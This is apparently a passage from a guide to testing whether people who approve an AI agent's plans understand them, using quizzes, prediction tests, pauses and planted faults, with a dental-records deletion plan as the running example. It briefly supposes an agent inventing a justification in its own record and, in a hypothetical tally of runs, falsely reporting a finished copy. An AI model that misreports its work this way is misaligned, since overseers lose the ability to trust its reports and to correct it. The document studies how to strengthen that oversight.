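With two other instruments, people answer in their own words. Researchers use these mostly when illness may affect someone's ability to decide. The University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC) has ten questions worth up to two points each and takes about five minutes. The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR) is a 15- to 20-minute interview in which the interviewer explains the study in parts and asks the person to describe each part back. It has separate scores for understanding the information (0–26), appreciating how it applies to oneself (0–6), reasoning about the choice (0–8) and expressing a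 decision (0–2).

The separate score for appreciation is useful because a patient may explain randomisation perfectly and still expect their own doctor to choose their treatment. The equivalent for an agent's plan is knowing what the steps would do to the particular database and patients involved.

### How well self-ratings match test scores

All 15 women in Galway scored higher on perceived understanding (average 91.7) than on measured understanding (average 72.4). The two scales measure different things, so the 19-point gap is not by itself a measure of overconfidence. A rating of four out of five converts to 75, but there is no reason to treat that as equivalent to getting 75% of the facts right.

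Individual questions give better evidence. None of the 15 women correctly rejected the statement that all the treatments in the trial were standard for their condition, but 13 gave themselves the top rating for how well they understood which treatments were experimental.

Self-ratings were also a poor guide to who understood more. The correlation between the two scores was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 15 women, it could easily have arisen by chance. Among 207 cancer patients in Boston who took the original questionnaire, the correlation was 0.25, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe a study of 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina in which 51.4% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% showed high knowledge when tested.

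*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found more accurate self-assessment among 54 computer science students who had built a small website with AI help. Students who said they understood their code tended to score higher on questions about it, and those who expected it to be easy to extend did better when they tried. This may be because they had just worked with the code and seen whether they could make it do what they wanted. A manager who approves a plan after reading it gets no such feedback before the agent starts.

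Self-ratings could not replace a test even if they correlated strongly with test scores. If every approver overestimated their understanding by the same amount, the ratings would rank approvers in the correct order but overstate how much each one understood.

### Quizzing people who worked with AI

The study by Balepur and colleagues is one of two recent experiments that used quizzes to find out what people knew after AI had done some of their work. In the other, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write complete solutions, and the rest had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI help. It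 covered the ideas behind Trio, what pieces of code do and how to find errors in them.

The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a difference of 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. Anthropic gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill people most need to check an AI system's work, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

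Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Four developers who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while two who let it write the code and then asked questions about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to work, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions. People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, which is another reason not to treat keyboard activity as evidence of understanding.

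The quiz tested what the developers had learned about Trio, and none of them was approving a plan. The finding that applies to plan approval is that finishing a task is poor evidence of understanding it. Everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 developers in the other group ran out of time on the second.

Balepur and colleagues came closer to the approver's situation by asking people about their own project. Students built a variation on tic-tac-toe using either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students who used the agent met more of the game's requirements but scored much lower on 12 questions about the code.

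Agent users were worse than the others at recognising parts of their code and at saying what a piece of it was for, but did about as well on questions about how the website would behave if the code changed. The researchers suggest that the behaviour questions may have been too easy, or that the students understood what the website did without knowing the code. A tester who had asked only about behaviour might have concluded that the agent did not harm understanding.

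Questions for approvers should usually be about the agent's behaviour. The manager needs to know which patients will lose their records, but doesn't need to remember what the agent calls its deletion step.

### Writing questions for an agent's plan

The tester writes one question for each material fact. A good question requires the approver to apply the plan by predicting what will happen in a particular case. The wrong options should come from real misreadings. To collect them, the tester can show the plan to a few colleagues, ask them open-ended questions and note their mistakes. If the tester invents options that nobody would believe, approvers can find the right answer by elimination.

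For the dental plan, four questions might look like this.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong options and the misreading behind each |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient was last seen in 2023, at the branch that keeps visits on paper. What happens to their record? | The agent deletes it, because the database shows no visit | It stays, because 2023 is less than five years ago (confuses real visits with logged ones); the agent asks the branch first (invents a check); the agent marks it inactive (confuses deleting with archiving) |
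| 2. A week after the agent finishes, staff need a record that it deleted. Where can they find it? | Nowhere, unless the practice made a separate backup | In the billing company's older copy (misses the overwriting); in the billing company's new copy (forgets that the deletions come first); in the agent's history (assumes it keeps what it deletes) |
| 3. A patient last visited in 2015 and has an old-looking address. What does the agent do? | It emails the patient and deletes the record, even if they reply | It emails the patient and keeps the record (thinks one step cancels the other); it keeps the record if they reply (invents an exception); the plan does not settle this (misses that both rules apply) |
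| 4. The agent stops halfway through merging duplicate records. What happens next? | The plan does not settle this | It undoes the merges; it moves on to the emails; it waits for the manager (each assumes a rule that the plan does not contain) |

An approver can answer questions 3 and 4 from the plan alone. Question 2 also requires knowing that the new copy replaces the old one, which the manager would have to learn from the billing company. A low score on only question 2 would therefore suggest that the plan is missing information. "The plan does not settle this" is a wrong option in question 3 so that approvers can't assume it is always right.

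Question 1 mentions the paper branch, so it tests only whether the manager can work out the consequence once reminded. To find out whether they would have thought of the branch themselves, the tester should first ask an open-ended question, such as "Which current patients, if any, could lose their records?"

People who know the database and the agent should try the questions before any approver does. If these experts disagree with the answer key, either the key is wrong or they share the misunderstanding, and the tester needs to find out which. When 61 clinicians involved in the Boston patients' trials took the QuIC, only 28 agreed that the main reason for cancer trials is to improve treatment for future patients, which is the answer in the key.

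### Why copying the plan should not earn the mark

If the tester asks, "Which records will the agent delete?", the manager can answer correctly by copying "the records of patients with no visit in five years" from the plan. The answer doesn't show whether the manager knows that the rule catches current patients or pictures only people who moved away.

Teach-back avoids this problem if the marking is strict. It means asking people to explain in their own words what they have agreed to. Doctors and nurses also use it to help patients understand, but here it serves only as a measurement. The manager's instruction might be: "Explain to the staff at each branch what will happen to their patients' records, and what could go wrong." The tester then marks the explanation against a rubric with a separate entry for each material fact. For the deletions, it could read:

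| Marks | What the explanation contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | The plan's own wording, a close paraphrase of it, or a mistake about which records will go |
| 1 | The point that the agent relies on visits logged in the database |
| 2 | The further point that current patients of the paper branch would lose their records |

The answer "It will remove people who haven't been in for five years" gets no marks because it only rephrases the plan. "Anyone whose visits we never typed in will look inactive" gets one mark, and adding "so we'd lose everyone at the paper branch" gets the second. Understanding that the deletions are permanent is marked separately, since an approver may understand one danger and miss the other.

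Two people should mark each explanation without knowing who wrote it or what score the other gave. If they often disagree, the rubric is too vague to produce reliable scores. Teach-back favours people who express themselves well, so markers should be able to ask a neutral follow-up question, such as "How would the agent know that?", before deciding that the approver doesn't understand.

### Correcting for guesses

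Some approvers will choose the right option by luck. With four options, a person who knows nothing and guesses at random is right 25% of the time. Let *k* be the share of approvers who know the answer, *p* the share who answer correctly and *g* the chance that a guess is right. The correct answers come from those who know and from the guessers who are lucky:

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

Rearranging gives the share who know:

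*k* = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

If 70% of approvers answer a question correctly and a guess has a 25% chance of being right, about 60% knew the answer, since (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. The other 40% guessed, and a quarter of them were right, so about one in seven correct answers was luck.

This calculation assumes that everyone either knows the answer or guesses, that guessers are equally likely to choose any of the four options, and that everyone answers. Good questions are likely to break the second assumption, because their wrong options attract people who hold a particular misconception. Suppose 20% of approvers are sure that the 2023 patient's record will stay, so they choose that wrong answer instead of guessing. If 70% of all approvers answer correctly, about 67% must know the answer, so the standard correction gives too low a figure.

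Poor questions cause the opposite error. If everyone who doesn't know the answer can rule out two silly options and guess between the other two, they have a 50% chance of being right. A result of 70% then means that only 40% knew the answer. The tester can check for this by giving the questions to people who have never seen the plan and using their success rate as *g*. Balepur and colleagues ran a similar check on questions for which an AI model had written the wrong options. Two students who had not seen the code got 38% right, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the wording was not giving the answers away.

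The correction estimates how many people in a group knew something, but it can't identify them. Several questions test an individual's understanding better than one, because lucky guesses are less likely to produce a high score. Someone who guesses on all four dental questions has a 1 in 256 chance of getting them all right and about a 5% chance of getting at least three.

### What can distort the results

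A test taken with the plan out of sight measures memory as well as understanding. The Galway women answered their questionnaire an average of 18 days after consenting, and one study in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review tested some people five years later. Tam and colleagues found that when researchers tested people later, fewer could name a risk or understood confidentiality. Balepur and colleagues also hid all but short extracts of the students' code, so some wrong answers may reflect forgetting. Approvers decide with the plan in front of them, so they should be able to see it during the test too, which is another reason to avoid questions they can answer by copying from it.

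A test can also improve the understanding it is meant to measure. One consent questionnaire in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review had begun as a teaching aid. If the manager sees the question about the 2023 patient before deciding, they may notice the danger and reject the plan. The patients would benefit, but the organisation would not learn what managers understand when nobody quizzes them. The tester should therefore record the decision first, ask the questions immediately afterwards and keep the agent from starting until someone has marked the answers. Keeping the quiz unannounced also helps, because people who expect one may read more carefully than usual. Balepur and colleagues did not tell their students about the questions until they had finished the website.

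One question can give away the answer to another. In a trial run of their quiz, Shen and Tamkin watched people scroll between questions to work out answers from the code in other questions. They split the quiz over several pages so that the questions on each page gave no hints about one another. The dental questions have the same weakness, since the first reveals the problem with the paper branch. The open-ended question must come before that one, and approvers should not be able to go back and change their answer. If colleagues take the test on different days, the tester can also vary the branch and the date so that those who take it first can't pass on the answers.

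Approvers may also get their answers from an AI system. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings, and some used it for the quiz as well. The researchers solved the problem by switching to another recruitment service and checking screen recordings. An employee with an AI assistant open could do the same just as easily as these paid participants. Some approvers will have good reason to ask an AI system to explain a plan before they decide. A fair test would let them do so while they read the plan but not while they answer the questions, because the organisation wants to know what they understand after getting that help.

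AI systems can save work by marking the answers, but they introduce errors. Balepur and colleagues had a Gemini model mark the students' websites against a list of rules, and on a sample of 20 its marks agreed almost perfectly with a researcher's. However, those rules concerned features of a program, such as whether the page was centred, whereas marking a teach-back explanation requires telling whether someone has worked out a consequence of the plan or has only rephrased it fluently.

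Even a fairly accurate grader can distort the result. Suppose 40 of 100 approvers understand the deletions, and the grader passes 95% of them but also 20% of those who don't. It will pass 38 who understand and 12 who don't, so the organisation will record 50% understanding instead of 40%, and nearly a quarter of the passes will be wrong. To detect this, people should mark a random sample of the answers and count the grader's wrong passes and wrong failures separately.

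The grader also needs an answer key from someone who knows the data. Without one, an AI grader given only the plan may mark "the 2023 patient's record will stay" as correct, because it also lacks information about the paper branch. Similarly, if the agent writes the questions about its own plan, they cannot cover a fact it has missed.

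## Testing understanding by asking for predictions

In a prediction test, the tester describes a situation that the plan doesn't mention, asks the approver what the agent will do, and then runs the agent to find out. An approver who understands the plan can work out at least part of the answer, while memorising the plan is little help. The test also takes its correct answers from the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't depend on an answer key, as a quiz does, written by someone who may have missed the same things as the approver.

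### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a changed condition, meaning something that could plausibly happen during the work and that the plan does not cover.
2. Record the approver's prediction, with a reason, before running anything.
3. Run the agent several times in a sandbox, a closed test environment where its actions have no outside effect.
4. Compare the prediction with what the agent did.

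For the dental plan, suppose the connection to the billing company drops halfway through the final copy. The sandbox needs a database of invented patients, an email server that delivers nothing, and a stand-in for the billing company's computer that already holds an older copy of the database. Some of the invented patients should have visits recorded only on paper, since the main danger wouldn't show up if every visit were in the database. The tester then asks the manager three questions.

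| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Which records are missing from the practice's database when the connection drops? | The order of the steps. The agent has already deleted everyone with no logged visit in five years. |
| What will the agent do next? | The agent's habits and settings. It might try again, stop and tell the manager, or report that it has finished. |
| Can the practice still recover the deleted records? | How the billing company's system saves a new copy. If it replaces the old copy only when the new one is complete, the records are all still there. If it overwrites the old copy as it goes, some have gone. |

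Approvers can answer the question about missing records from the plan alone, so a wrong answer suggests they misread the plan. Predicting the agent's next move requires experience with the agent, and answering the question about recovery may require calling the billing company. The tester should therefore score the answers separately.

A manager who correctly predicts that the agent will try again might still see nothing wrong with that. But a successful second attempt would destroy the last copy of the deleted records, so the practice would be better off if the agent stopped. Testing only whether the manager can predict the agent's next move would miss this misunderstanding.

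A prediction can also be wrong because the agent departed from its plan, so the tester should check each wrong prediction against the plan before counting it against the approver. As with a quiz, the questions should come after the approver's decision so that they do not influence it.

### Pausing the work to ask questions

Pilots also have to keep track of a changing situation. Mica Endsley, who studied this in aviation, divided "situation awareness" into three levels: noticing what is present, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen soon. In Endsley's test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the tester pauses a task, blanks the screen, asks questions about each level, and marks the answers against the actual state of the task.

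The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) relies on self-ratings instead. After a task, people give ten ratings from 1 to 7, covering the demands on their attention (*D*), the attention they had available (*S*) and their understanding of the situation (*U*). The score is *U* − (*D* − *S*). Someone who felt alert and well informed can get a high score even if they misunderstood the situation.

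*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) used both tests with 31 people who guided 20 simulated robots towards a target and marked hazards for them to avoid. Each person did six five-minute tasks, two for each of three kinds of hazard. Each task stopped twice for 14 SAGAT questions and ended with the SART ratings.

On the second attempt, people with higher SAGAT scores tended to get the robots closer to the target (the correlation with distance was −0.61), whereas SART scores had no significant relationship with performance. Scores on questions about what would happen next correlated with distance about as strongly (−0.60) as scores on questions about what was present (−0.64), and more strongly than scores on questions about meaning (−0.32). The researchers focused on the second attempt partly because more of its correlations were significant, so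 the true correlations may be weaker.

The study is less clear about whether SAGAT and SART agree. Wattearachchi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between them, which would mean that people who knew more tended to rate their awareness lower, but their text describes the opposite. Another result suggests that the two can diverge. Between the first and second attempts, self-rated understanding rose significantly for two of the three kinds of hazard, but overall SAGAT scores did not change significantly. Higher ratings of familiarity drove the increase, so participants may have felt they understood more only because they had done the task before. An organisation should treat SART as a measure of perceived understanding, not a substitute for SAGAT.

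Pausing takes time and breaks concentration. In the robot study, sessions lasted up to two hours for half an hour of tasks, although they also included training and questionnaires. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, argue that real deployments need passive measurement with little interruption. Their robot estimates what a person knows about a house from where the person has been and which way they were facing. Software could similarly estimate what an approver knows from the panels they opened, but this would again confuse seeing something with understanding it.

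A long agent run is easier to pause than a flight, and a few questions at two or three unexpected moments may be enough. Suppose the dental agent has just finished its deletions. The tester pauses it, hides the activity display but leaves the plan visible, and asks:

- What has the agent done so far? (It has merged the duplicates, sent the emails and deleted the inactive records.)
- Could the practice still reverse the deletions? (Yes, from the billing company's older copy.)
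- When will that stop being possible? (When the agent overwrites that copy in the next step.)

Like a quiz, these questions may alert the manager to a danger they had missed. Pausing can also disturb the work if a login expires or the data changes. Both are reasons to use SAGAT in a sandbox or on a sample of runs.

### Predicting an AI system's output

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems call a model "simulatable" if a person can predict its output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to get a different output. For example, a tester could ask the practice manager what would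 have to be different for the agent to keep a patient's record.

Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both kinds of test with 32 undergraduates in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, although in their counterfactual test they changed the input and the students predicted the effect. The models predicted whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Students predicted the models' outputs without explanations and then again with them. The researchers balanced the cases between right and wrong model outputs so that students couldn't do well just by working out the correct answer.

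Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.7% of outputs for reviews and 70.7% for incomes, compared with about 50% for guessing. LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, was the only one of the five kinds of explanation that clearly helped with incomes, adding 11.3 percentage points. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case added 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests. The researchers made 20 comparisons on overlapping data, so luck could account for one of these gains. Students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether they would answer correctly after seeing it.

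Those models were far simpler than today's language models, which can explain their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions and asked them to predict its answers to related questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If a well-written plan has the same effect, approvers will feel much surer of what the agent will do but predict it hardly any better.

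The volunteers did worst when the new question reversed an assumption behind the original one, for example by replacing a king with a president. They predicted 36% of these answers correctly without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than tossing a coin. Their comments suggest this was partly because explanations of the original answer often did not address the changed condition. A plan written for the normal case may leave approvers equally unprepared for a failed copy.

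Reading a model's reasoning may not help much either. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 graduates the text that two models produced while solving simple maths problems, and asked them which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if it were missing. They were right 29% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. The task is more artificial than predicting an agent's next action, and in one example the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Still, approvers who have read an agent's reasoning may be wrong about what its next step depends on.

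People may also expect AI systems to behave better than they do. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants predicted a chatbot's traits from instructions they had written for it. They overestimated desirable traits and underestimated sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, compared with measurements of the model's internal activity. A prediction test should therefore include cases where the agent does something unwelcome, because otherwise people could score well just by assuming it will behave well.

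Some researchers use language models instead of people to make the predictions, with conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations models gave of their own answers helped the predictors for every model evaluated. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from ordinary models did not help, and those from models trained to explain themselves misled the stronger predictors with confident claims that were often wrong. A language model is also a poor substitute for a particular approver. The model Hong and Roth tested agreed with their volunteers' yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time.

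All these studies concern predictions about single outputs or pieces of text. They can help us design a test for approvers, but they don't measure how well approvers would predict an agent's work over several steps.

### Recording what would have changed the choice

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that an agent's record should make such predictions possible. For every consequential choice, the agent would record the options, its recommendation, reasons and confidence, and the condition under which it would have chosen differently. The dental agent might write that it chose to delete inactive records instead of archiving them, but would archive them if some visits were missing from the database. A manager who read that condition might well think of the paper branch.

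An agent could invent a condition to make its choice look reasonable, so Lumbroso adds a "reconstruction test". A second reader, who took no part in the work, sees only the record and learns of a change to the task, such as a branch that keeps its visits on paper. The reader predicts whether the agent would still delete the records. The tester then runs the original request twice on the same version of the model, once unchanged and once with the new fact, without showing the model the record either time.

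| Reader's prediction | The agent archives instead | The agent still deletes |
|---|---|---|
| The choice will change | The record correctly predicted the agent's behaviour | The agent may have invented the condition, or had good reason to ignore it |
| The choice will stay the same | Something missing from the record may have affected the choice, or the agent may vary from run to run | The choice was stable, as predicted |

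The tester should also try a change that ought to make no difference, such as a new colour for the practice's logo. If the record gives the reader no basis for a prediction, Lumbroso reports the case separately. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) used a similar rule and called such cases "unsimulatable". These cases show an approver where the plan needs more detail.

The most common defect Lumbroso found was stating the consequences of a mistake instead of the condition that would change the agent's choice. For example, an entry might say "If this is wrong, staff will spend a week re-entering patients," which gives the reader no way to predict when the agent would do something else. In an audit of ten such entries from Lumbroso's own projects, all ten had this defect.

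No controlled evidence yet shows that the proposal improves oversight. Lumbroso presents the paper's episodes of delegating work to AI as illustrations from one practitioner's experience, and has not run the reconstruction test on any of the paper's cases. The test also evaluates the record rather than the person who approved the plan. An organisation could adapt it by asking the approver to make the predictions and comparing the approver's accuracy with that of people who saw the same plan without the extra conditions.

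### Agents that vary from run to run

Suppose the tester runs the failed-copy case 20 times. The agent tries again and completes the copy in 14 runs, stops and tells the manager in four, and reports success with only half a copy in two. Even a manager who knows the agent perfectly can make a single prediction that is right in at most 70% of runs, which is that the agent will try again. For a test with several cases, the highest achievable score is the average, across cases, of the share of runs that end in the most common outcome.

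The tester can get around this limit by asking the approver how many of the 20 runs will end in each way. The answer also shows whether the approver knows about rare outcomes, such as a false report of success. However, 20 runs may be too few for those outcomes to appear. An outcome that happens in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of the 20.

Levy and colleagues removed random variation from their models' output by setting them to produce the most probable next word every time. This makes an experiment cleaner, but an approver needs to predict what the agent their organisation actually uses will do.

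Results can also go out of date. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that retains information may behave differently from week to week without any declared change to the system. A manager who predicted the agent's behaviour well in March may predict it badly in June, so the tester should record the agent's version and stored memory and repeat the test after either changes substantially.

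### A control group that has not seen the plan

An approver who has experience with an agent can predict its behavior well without reading the plan. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media posts in the order an algorithm had ranked them, without explaining the algorithm. Participants then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They did best when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea and applied it much as they would, even if it used a language model. When the algorithm didn't meet all of these conditions, their accuracy was close to guessing. A manager who has watched an agent retry failed copies for months could predict another retry without opening the plan.

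General knowledge can help too. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how another model would classify texts. On several sets of texts, the predictors scored above 70% when given only the task description and category names. The other model was wrong in half the cases, so always predicting the correct category would have scored only 50%. To reach 70%, the predictors must also have matched at least 40% of the other model's mistakes.

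The tester needs a control group that has not seen the plan to separate this background knowledge from what people learn by reading it. The tester randomly divides people with similar experience of the agent into two groups, gives both groups the manager's original request and the same changed conditions, and shows the plan to only one. If the readers predict 72% of outcomes, the control group predicts 60%, and run-to-run variation limits everyone to 80%, reading the plan added 12 of a possible 20 percentage points. Testing the same people before and after they read the plan would require fewer participants, but they might improve just by thinking about the cases a second time.

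If the two groups score the same, the readers may not have understood the plan, or the cases may have been too easy to predict without it. Some cases should therefore involve instructions that differ from the agent's usual behaviour. If the dental plan told the agent to stop after a failed copy, experienced people who had not read the plan would probably predict a retry, while attentive readers would predict a stop.

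A high score in the control group means only that approvers' correct predictions are not evidence that they understood this particular plan. They may still understand the agent well from experience, and that knowledge can help them make a good decision.

The comparison needs about 240 independent predictions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 72% at the usual 5% significance level. Several predictions from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. A company that sells an agent to many practices could collect enough predictions, but a single practice probably could not.

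## Planting faults: the method and what code review shows

An approver's job is to stop bad plans and let good ones through, and taking quizzes or prediction tests is not part of it. A tester can measure how well approvers do their job by mixing plans with known faults among sound ones and counting how many of each they reject. Anthropic used this method when it planted a dangerous command for its paid testers. Because the tester knows which plans are faulty, the test gives a catch rate and a false alarm rate, which an approval log cannot provide.

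### Building a planted fault

The method has five steps:

1. Take a plan that people who know the data agree is sound.
2. Choose one material fact and change the plan so that the fact no longer holds.
3. Ask the same people to confirm that the change makes the plan unacceptable and that nothing else is wrong with it.
4. Mix the faulty plan with sound ones, and make sure that approving it cannot set anything in motion.
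5. Record the approver's decision, the reason for it, and the step they objected to.

The dental plan has too many faults to serve as the starting point, so suppose the practice first corrects it. Staff check the duplicates by hand and type the paper branch's visits into the database. In the last step, the agent now saves the new copy at the billing company without replacing last month's copy. The tester then plants a fault by changing that step to "Copy the result to the billing company, replacing last month's copy." With this change, the practice could no longer recover a deleted record, and a manager who approves the faulty version has probably not understood that.

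Another version could leave out the paper branch's visits, contradicting the fact that current patients keep their records. The tester should not put both faults in one plan, because a rejection would not show which fact the manager had understood.

The manager must also know enough to recognise the fault. If nobody has told them that the practice requires deletions to be recoverable, they can understand a plan perfectly well and still approve one whose deletions are permanent. The sound plans need some harmless rewording too, or a manager who remembers the original could find the fault by looking for the line that changed.

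In a sandbox, the agent can carry out a faulty plan on invented patients without harming anyone. If the tester plants faults during ordinary work, the software must stop every planted plan from running, even if the approver accepts it. It must then tell the approver that the plan was a test and show them the real one, or they will think the job is done.

### Scoring the answers

An approver can get a perfect catch rate by rejecting every plan. Psychologists deal with this problem by separating sensitivity (how well a person can tell faulty items from sound ones) from response bias (how readily they say no when unsure).

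Imagine that each plan causes the approver some unease. Faulty plans cause more on average, but some sound plans look worrying and some faulty ones look fine. The approver rejects any plan that causes more unease than they will tolerate. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average unease from faulty plans and from sound plans, in standard deviations. Response bias is the level of unease at which the approver starts rejecting plans. A nervous approver rejects more plans of both kinds than a trusting one, but the two may have the same d′.

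The formula is:

d′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 6.25% becomes −1.53. A common measure of bias, *c*, is the average of the two *z* values with its sign reversed. A positive *c* means the approver leans towards approving.

Suppose two approvers each judge 200 plans, of which 40 are faulty.

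| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans rejected | 30 of 40 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Sound plans rejected | 10 of 160 (6.25%) | 90 of 160 (56.25%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Response bias (*c*) | 0.43, leans towards approving | −0.42, leans towards rejecting |

A and B have the same catch rate, but B can barely tell faulty plans from sound ones. If 10 of the next 1,000 plans were faulty and nothing else changed, each would catch seven or eight of them. A would also reject about 62 sound plans, and B about 557. People would probably soon stop taking B's objections seriously.

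The formula doesn't work if someone catches every fault or never raises a false alarm, because *z* is then infinite. The usual remedy is to treat a perfect score as if it included half an error, so 40 out of 40 becomes 39.5 out of 40. Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. With 30 catches out of 40, the 95% confidence interval for A's true catch rate runs from about 60% to 86%.

### Why rare faults are easier to miss

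One plan in five was faulty in that example. In everyday use the share may be one in a hundred or lower, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the same pattern in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer. Even among uncommon targets, people can miss the rarer ones more often. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

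Experts doing their real jobs also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

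Besides seeing a different number of cancers than in the clinic, the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that, if anything, this knowledge should have made the radiologists less careful.

Most of the evidence suggests that rarity changes people's bias but not their sensitivity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. If such a shift lowered Approver A's false alarm rate from 6.25% to 1% while d′ stayed at 2.2, A's catch rate would drop from 75% to about 45%.

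A test with many faults is therefore likely to overstate the share of faults an approver catches on an ordinary day, though its d′ may still be fairly accurate. The size of the error is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every search whether they were right, which repeatedly confirmed that targets were rare. Approvers seldom get such feedback, so the effect on them could be weaker. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished.

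Some misses may be slips that people could correct. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed rare targets because they had got used to answering quickly, and that they could catch their mistakes when allowed to change their last answer. That explanation may fit a one-line permission prompt better than a plan that takes several minutes to read.

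To measure everyday performance, the tester has to plant faults about as rarely as real ones occur. At a fault rate of 1%, a test with 40 faults needs 4,000 items. Few approvers see that many plans, but a group might over several months. Evans and colleagues likewise treated the whole service as a single reader, since each radiologist saw only about eight of the planted cases.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

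Airport security routinely plants faults. Software called Threat Image Projection adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to some X-ray images of passengers' bags. Many countries require it (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*), and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. A screener who spots a fake threat learns immediately that it was fake, and one whose monthly results fall below a set standard has to take further training.

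Planting targets can change how well people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a rare letter T among Ls. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added searches that always contained a T and pointed it out to them afterwards. When students had to look for both T and O but the added searches contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other.

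If the dental practice always planted faults in the copying step, its managers might learn to check that step and still overlook the paper branch. Their scores would rise more than their understanding of plans in general. The tester should vary the faults and save some kinds for later tests.

### What code reviewers miss

Code review is the closest existing practice to approving an agent's plan. A reviewer reads someone else's change to a program, then approves it or asks for corrections. In a 2013 study at Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. Reviewers can read and run the finished code, whereas people approving a plan have only a description of work to come.

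Two experiments show how often reviewers overlook planted security flaws. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 participants, most of them experienced developers, reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about security. For 80 participants, the code contained a textbook flaw called SQL injection. It inserted whatever a user typed directly into a database command, which would let an attacker add commands of their own. The other 66 saw code that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain something by entering a negative one.

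Both flaws come from failing to check what users enter, and reviewers could find either one from the code on the screen. Yet 52 of the 80 caught the SQL injection, and only 14 of the 66 caught the unchecked number. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, and seven of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did.

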